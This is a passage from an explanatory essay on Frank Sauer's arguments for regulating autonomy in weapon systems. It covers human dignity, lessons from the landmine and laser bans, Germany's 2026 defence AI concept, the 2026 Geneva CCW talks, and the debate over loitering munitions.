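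It also makes a simple ban harder to defend. If Phalanx is autonomous, banning autonomous weapons would remove a defence that saves sailors' lives. Sauer responded by proposing rules that vary by target and setting. A frigate on the open sea can fire at incoming missiles by itself for short periods and still be under human control, because people designed the system for that task and decide when to use it. In a city, a person who understands the situation would have to trigger every shot from a tank gun. In 2018 the Heinrich Böll Foundation still called for a global ban in its preface to *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, by Amoroso, Sauer and colleagues, which was produced by a task force that Sauer coordinated. By 2021 Sauer preferred the word "regulation".

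### Human dignity

The argument from escalation does not explain what would be wrong with a machine that killed only enemy soldiers and never started a war by accident. Campaigners had mostly relied on the law of war, which requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, and argued that machines could not do this. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Rosert and Sauer agreed but thought it unwise to put this argument first, because better software might one day make it obsolete and because it implied that machines may kill soldiers as long as civilians are safe.

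They proposed starting from human dignity instead, arguing that a machine that decides to kill treats its victim as a data point and has no conception of what it means to take a life. Sauer later compared this argument with a 2006 ruling by Germany's Constitutional Court, which struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court held that the state may not use the passengers as mere instruments for saving people on the ground.

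The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the most serious case on the other side, arguing that robots might one day obey the law of war better than soldiers do because they do not panic, tire or take revenge. If he is right, and a machine would kill five civilians where soldiers would kill ten, anyone who judges by results has to prefer the machine. Sauer doubts that the technology can do this yet, but his deeper reply is that some acts are wrong whatever their results. In this example, following that principle would mean five more civilian deaths, and his argument will probably persuade only people who already accept such limits.

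Others object that it makes no difference to the dead who or what killed them. Rosert and Sauer replied that it matters to the person dying, who should at least die by a human decision, and even more to society, because a country may stop caring about the killing if no soldier has to carry it on their conscience. The point about society seems the stronger of the two when autonomous weapons are compared with older ones, because an artillery crew that fires at map coordinates still has to live with what it did. But such a crew does not recognise its victims as individuals either, and the computer scientist Amanda Sharkey has argued that autonomous weapons are not unique in offending dignity.

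Rosert and Sauer also had a tactical reason. They thought most people react to killer robots instinctively, rather than from knowledge of the law. In the campaign's own 2018 survey, 61 per cent of respondents worldwide opposed such weapons, up from 56 per cent two years earlier.

### What lasers and landmines can teach campaigners

Rosert and Sauer then asked whether the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was following the wrong model. Their article was published in *Contemporary Security Policy*, online in 2020 and in print in 2021, and won the journal's Bernard Brodie Prize for 2022. They compared the campaign with those against blinding lasers and anti-personnel landmines, looking at how campaigners described the problem, how they won over governments and the public, and where they sought an agreement. Both earlier campaigns had succeeded, but against different weapons and in different forums.

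| | Blinding lasers | Landmines | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people had to picture | Sudden, permanent blindness | Civilians killed or maimed by mines | A software function |
| Main legal argument | Unnecessary suffering | Harm to civilians | Harm to civilians, but less clear-cut |
| Military value | A niche | Specific and partly replaceable | High in many kinds of weapon |
| Forum | CCW, ban agreed in 1995 | Outside the UN, treaty in 1997 | CCW, talks since 2014 |

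The laser campaign relied on quiet persuasion. The Red Cross held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991, and the United States eventually moved from opposing a ban to leading support for it. Even then, states banned only lasers designed to blind people permanently. On landmines, the CCW produced weak rules, so sympathetic governments and campaigners negotiated a full ban outside it.

As Lawfare describes it, the killer-robots campaign sought a ban in advance and warned of violations of the law of war and devastating consequences for civilians, closely following the landmine model. Rosert and Sauer recommended three changes. The first was to stress dignity. The second was to demand a duty to keep human control instead of a ban, because, as IFSH's *How (not) to stop the killer robots* explains, they thought states could not ban autonomous weapons as a category. The third was to stay in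 the CCW but challenge its custom of deciding by consensus, which lets a single state block an agreement, and press for a majority vote.

The advice on wording follows well from the functional view, but the advice on the forum is more doubtful. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* points out that the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions each left the CCW after one failed attempt, while the killer-robots campaign stayed for two conference cycles over ten years. The comparison cannot settle the matter, because Rosert and Sauer chose two successful campaigns and no failed one, and a failed campaign might have used the same tactics.

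The best forum also depends on which danger matters most. A treaty without the United States, Russia and China could still help stigmatise killing by machine, much as the landmine treaty has influenced some states that never joined. But it would do nothing to stop American and Chinese swarms from triggering attacks by each other. A majority vote in the CCW would have the same limit, since no state has to join a treaty it voted against.

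### Difficult but feasible

In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer accepted that military advantage was a major obstacle to regulation. Autonomy lets one person direct dozens or hundreds of machines, removes the radio link that an enemy can jam and, above all, lets the machines react faster. Russia said that existing law was enough, and India saw a chance to catch up with more advanced armed forces. The war in Ukraine has since strengthened the military case for autonomy, because both sides jam drones heavily and a drone that can finish its attack without a radio link is more likely to get through.

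Sauer replied that the gains would be short-lived and the risks lasting, because rivals would soon have the same software and each side would be left with its weaknesses. An enemy can send a drone false GPS signals or alter what its cameras see. Even at the software industry's best rate of 0.1 to 0.5 errors per 1,000 lines of code, a weapon with eight million lines would have 800 to 4,000 errors. These are good reasons for all the major powers to want limits together, but they give no single power a reason to go first. Sauer points out that great powers have agreed to control nuclear, chemical and biological weapons before. Limits on software would be harder to check than limits on nuclear missiles, which can be counted.

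His plan for the Geneva talks had three steps. States would first agree on wording that makes human control a duty, then study particular weapons and situations together, and finally write rules that vary with the weapon, the target, the surroundings and the length of the mission. He expected the talks to produce no more than "soft law", such as a political declaration or a list of good practices, and thought that binding rules might have to come from another forum.

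## Whom has he advised, and what became of the advice?

Sauer has advised disarmament campaigners, an arms project, members of the Bundestag and diplomats in Geneva, often in the same years. Most of this advice is hard to trace to a result. The exception is his call for Germany to write its own rules on autonomy in weapons. The defence ministry adopted such rules in 2026, and a public argument about them followed.

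### Committees and panels

His longest-running role is at ICRAC, a network of scholars that Jürgen Altmann, Robert Sparrow and two others founded in 2009. Sauer has been a member since 2010, according to the online course unit *Autonomy in weapons systems*. In 2012 the Pentagon issued the first doctrine on autonomy in weapons. Human Rights Watch, prompted by ICRAC, then began building the coalition that became the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Sauer also did some routine work. *Frank Sauer*, ICRAC's archive of his posts, includes the committee's statements to two CCW meetings in 2018, one of which his colleague Roser Martínez Quirante delivered. ICRAC's website still has a profile of him that lists his current post in Munich.

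The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW) was closer to government. The German Foreign Office funded it, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Elisabeth Hoffberger-Pippan*, a profile of one of the panel's heads. Researchers at the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP), a Berlin think tank that advises the government and the Bundestag, ran it. The panel's first report was Dahlmann and Dickow (2017), *Focus on Technology and Application of Autonomous Weapons*. In December 2015, Sauer, both editors and two other researchers had published a method for assessing the risks of autonomous weapons.

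Sauer was a member of the iPRAW panel when he published *Stepping back from the brink*, according to the author note in the International Review of the Red Cross. The ICRC's undated contributor page for him, who wrote there in September 2021, lists him as a senior advisor to the panel. His Metis Institute profile still lists iPRAW but gives no dates, so it is unclear whether the role continues.

The same profile lists the working group on the responsible use of new technologies in FCAS, and the ICRC page describes him as a subject matter expert in that group. Airbus, one of the companies developing the system, set up the group with Fraunhofer FKIE, a German research institute that works largely on defence. A manufacturer has an interest in being able to point to outside experts on ethics, but such a group can also be useful because the aircraft hasn't been built yet and engineers can still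 change its design.

Sauer's profile lists expert testimony to the Bundestag and work at the United Nations in Geneva, again without dates. He and Altmann wrote a report on the first CCW meeting of experts on autonomous weapons, in May 2014. The journalist Thomas Wiegold writes that Sauer worked as an expert in the CCW talks for a time, so that work has probably ended. Dickow, iPRAW's coordinator, also gave a Bundestag subcommittee written evidence on Germany's part in efforts to ban or restrict autonomous weapons (*Stellungnahme zur öffentlichen Sitzung*, 2019).

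Sauer's other memberships concern security more broadly. They include a Körber Foundation task force on the European security order and an Atlantic Council initiative on US-German relations. In May 2025 he became a fellow of a Bavarian research alliance on peace and conflict.

### Three theses for a German rule

Sauer had recommended a German policy document on human control over weapons as early as 2018. In 2022 he and Vanessa Vohs, a security researcher, argued for one in "Germany Needs a National Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems", an article on a website that collected views on the national security strategy the government was then drafting. That July, Vohs suggested in a co-written paper, published by SWP (2022), that the defence ministry and the Foreign Office prepare a national position because the Geneva talks might fail.

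Sauer set out the argument at length in *Drei Thesen zur nationalen Regulierung von Autonomie in Waffensystemen* ("Three theses on national regulation of autonomy in weapon systems"), a 2023 essay for the Konrad Adenauer Foundation. He wrote that the Bundeswehr already used autonomy, for example in its Patriot air defence missiles and on its frigates, and should continue to, but that it lacked a binding rule. Three coalition agreements in a row had rejected weapons beyond human control, but only in a sentence or a short passage. The United States had had a directive since 2012, and France had adopted the report of an ethics commission as its guideline. Sauer thought it pointless to wait for the United Nations. He wanted Germany to regulate itself first, which would give it more credibility when it argued for an international agreement.

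His first thesis was that specialists already agreed that the division of tasks between humans and machines needed regulating, rather than a class of weapon. He expected almost every weapon to soon be able to select and engage targets by itself at the push of a button.

The second thesis was that the form of regulation was also clear. Germany should require meaningful human control over all Bundeswehr weapons. It should give up any weapon whose design rules out that control, and any that targets only people, for instance by recognising faces, body heat or gait. Officers would then turn these principles into detailed procedures for each kind of unit, "from the frigate to the infantry platoon".

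His third thesis was that none of this would put the Bundeswehr at a disadvantage. He argued that it had no intention of using autonomous weapons against people and could use all other kinds as long as humans kept control. He again used a frigate defending itself at sea as the easy case. Infantry using a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds something to strike) in a city would have to select and engage the target themselves.

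The third thesis is the most open to dispute. It holds well for missile defence, where the rules would change little, but in street fighting a platoon that has to choose every target could be slower than an enemy that lets its drones choose. Sauer replied that soldiers would want to keep the decision for their own protection, because machines cope badly with unfamiliar situations and are easy to fool. He pointed to the disappointing progress of self-driving cars, but that example is weaker now that driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities. His point about deception holds up better, because an enemy will try to fool a drone, whereas other drivers don't usually try to make a taxi fail.

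### What the ministry adopted

In November 2025 the German defence ministry (BMVg) was planning to present a long-awaited AI concept at the end of the year, according to Table.Media's *AI in weapon systems* (2025). The concept took effect on 9 April 2026, and a public version, BMVg's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), followed in August. Most of the public version covers ordinary matters such as training, data protection and office software, but a few pages deal with weapons.

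The concept's central point on weapons is that human control is not the same as human interaction. Under the concept, people interact with a weapon during target selection and engagement whenever possible, but not every use requires it. The amount of interaction needed depends on the setting, and may be less in the air or at sea, far from civilians, than in a city.

Suppose an officer on a frigate authorises its defences to fire at drones that come within five kilometres over the next ten minutes. If the system then shoots down twelve drones, nobody has approved the individual shots, but the officer has decided what the system may shoot at, where and for how long. Under the concept, this can count as control without interaction.

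The concept's standard is "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase from the Paris Declaration of February 2025, which Germany supported. The concept lists conditions that Germany and France consider necessary, several of which resemble Sauer's earlier proposals.

| | Sauer's essay (2023) | The ministry's concept (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Operators can foresee the weapon's effects | People understand how it works and how surroundings affect it |
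| During use | Operators can manage the effects at any time | People can evaluate and monitor its reliability |
| Limits | Procedures vary with the setting | People fix the aim, target types, duration and area of each mission |
| Responsibility | Every effect is traceable to a person | People answer for the weapon's use and for violations of the law of war |
| Cities | Infantry select and engage targets themselves | More interaction may be necessary than at sea |

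The largest difference is in what happens during use. Someone monitoring a weapon's reliability may notice that it is going wrong and still be unable to stop it. The ministry's list does not include a duty to build in a way of stopping the weapon, though the list is explicitly incomplete and so does not rule one out. Frequent updates could also make the demand for understanding harder to meet. The concept provides for new software during a mission, once testers have revalidated it, so a soldier may have trained on a version that behaves differently.

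The ministry also kept a kind of definition that Sauer had dismissed as unworkable. Under it, a lethal autonomous weapon must be meant mainly to use deadly force only against people, and must perceive, decide, act rationally and learn without any human influence or control. This excludes a drone that attacks tanks, as well as one that attacks people but does not learn. Germany says it supports an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons, but a ban using this definition would require it to give up almost nothing.

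The ministry ended up close to what Sauer had recommended, but these similarities do not show that it followed him. Diplomats and the Red Cross had been discussing the same ideas for years, and the list comes from a position Germany shares with France. The head of the ministry's Innovation and Cyber Department approved the concept, whereas the Metis Institute advises the Policy Department.

The titles of two articles on Sauer's own list of publications suggest that he welcomed new rules that summer and did not regard the end of a general requirement for a human in the loop as a loss. On 15 July 2026 he published "Endlich! Zeitgemäße Regeln für den Umgang mit Waffenautonomie" ("Finally! Up-to-date rules for dealing with weapon autonomy") in a *Tagesspiegel* briefing. A day later, he and Vohs published "Bye bye, human in the loop" in the journal *Internationale Politik*, with a subtitle that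 also uses "finally" about the new rules. Neither title identifies the rules, and both articles appeared before the public version of the AI concept.

### Has human control become looser?

In *Autonome Waffen*, an investigation for the German newsroom Correctiv, Eckert (2026) argued that the government now understands human control more broadly. In 2020, the government told the Left Party's parliamentary group that a human must decide on, control and answer for the use of a weapon, and that the decision to use lethal force must remain with humans. Eckert read the new concept as allowing weapons to act alone as long as a person is involved somewhere in the process.

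The ministry answered that humans still decide whether to use military force, and that how far a weapon may act by itself depends on the individual case. In one example it gave, a ship's defences engage incoming missiles, drones or attack boats after a human has authorised them to fire. In the other, a weapon lays down suppressive fire on enemy positions, without further human interaction, so that isolated soldiers can be rescued. The ministry did not say which steps of an attack a human must always take.

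The difference from 2020 is smaller than it looks. The earlier answer required a human to decide on the use of a weapon "as such", including its limits and conditions, but not to approve every shot. German frigates and Patriot batteries could already fire automatically then. The ministry now says openly, and about weapons in general, that some attacks need no human interaction.

The critics have a better case on the second example. Enemy positions usually have people in them, and isolated soldiers may well be in a town. If a commander picks the position and the weapon only keeps firing at it, a person has still selected the target. If the weapon also finds the positions, it performs both critical functions against people on land. In his 2023 essay, Sauer would not allow infantry in a city to leave those functions to a machine. The ministry's example fits either reading, so it does not show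 where the limit is.

Others have asked for a firmer line. Fersen (2026), in *Deutschland lässt sich die Tür bei letalen autonomen Waffensystemen offen*, accused Germany of not ruling out lethal autonomous weapons and argued that humans should control every step in the use of military force. That would also rule out the frigate's automatic defences. The Social Democratic member of parliament Ralf Stegner called for clearer rules with the concept in mind, according to the news report *Stegner fordert klarere Regeln für KI-Waffen* (2026). The legal scholar Christian Marxsen (2026), in *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg*, argued more narrowly that the idea of human control still needs a more precise definition, and urged Germany to press for international rules.

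Sauer's plan partly answers these demands. He wanted a general rule first, then detailed procedures for each weapon and setting, so a vague general rule is tolerable if the procedures are strict. Outsiders can judge whether they are strict only if the Bundeswehr publishes enough of them, and it has good military reasons to keep many secret.

### Geneva in autumn 2026

The second half of the plan was to take the German position abroad, which Germany did. According to Eckert, Germany argued in Geneva that a human need not have permanent, direct control of a weapon. Sauer had made the same point with his frigate example. But the main obstacle in Geneva was opposition from Russia and the United States, which a clearer German position could do little to change.

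A group of government experts had a mandate from 2024 to 2026 to draft elements of a framework for autonomous weapons. Its last session ended on 5 September 2026, after an all-night negotiation, with a non-binding text that all sides accepted. Fersen reports that the United States and Russia pushed for softer wording into the night, and that Washington wanted more room on the exercise of human judgement. Nicole van Rooijen, head of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, said that changes in the final hours had considerably diluted three years of work, weakening both the definition of an autonomous weapon and the protection of civilians.

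The CCW's review conference in November was supposed to decide what to do with this text. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico but not Germany, proposed starting negotiations on rules. Russia rejected the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). On 21 November the states agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to the Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). They left open whether it would be binding.

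Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called this a significant achievement, though she acknowledged that it could also be seen as falling short. The talks had failed for anyone who wanted a treaty. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations, and most countries supported work on a treaty. The result bears out Sauer's 2023 prediction that the CCW would not reach consensus on firm rules. It also supports his view that Germany should not wait for the Geneva talks before regulating its own weapons.

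### The argument over loitering munitions

That same month, the Bundeswehr began testing the tactical use of loitering munitions in Lithuania. On 24 November, German media reported on a study by the Bundestag's research service that supposedly raised doubts about such weapons. The study, *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), finished on 6 November for a member of parliament, actually covers autonomous weapons in general. It concludes that autonomous functions are not unlawful in themselves, and that the law of war does not prescribe which decisions a human must take part in but requires every attack to comply with it, whoever or whatever decided on the attack.

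The study's most important passage for the German drones is about losing the radio link. An operator currently supervises the choice of target, although the software does much of the work and the operator may only confirm its steps. If the enemy then jams the link, the drone can fly the last stretch by itself. Wiegold (2026), in *Bundestags-Studie zu autonomen Waffen*, quotes the study's conditions for such cases. The drone should attack only a specific target that someone identified beforehand, within a very small area and a short time. If the time runs out or the drone leaves the area, it should switch itself off or return to base.

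Sauer told Wiegold that the study showed loitering munitions pose no problem of control if soldiers use them correctly. Wiegold disclosed that he and Sauer co-host a podcast, so this was not an independent check on Sauer's view. Sauer's comment is consistent with the 2023 essay, because a person still selects the target and the machine only completes the attack.

It is harder to reconcile with his demand that operators be able to intervene at any time. A drone flying at 200 km/h that loses its link 30 seconds before impact travels about 1.7 kilometres after anyone can call it off, and a civilian car may reach the target in that time. Sauer could fairly reply that nobody can call back an artillery shell either, and that a shell may be in the air for longer. But operators would then be relying on their ability to predict what the weapon will do instead of their ability to intervene, and the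 ministry's concept also moves in that direction.

His comment also claims a little more than the study does. The passage on lost links mostly reports conditions that others have proposed and does not assess any German drone. Whether the Bundeswehr's drones meet those conditions depends on how small the permitted area is, how long the drone may fly alone and how reliably it recognises its assigned target.
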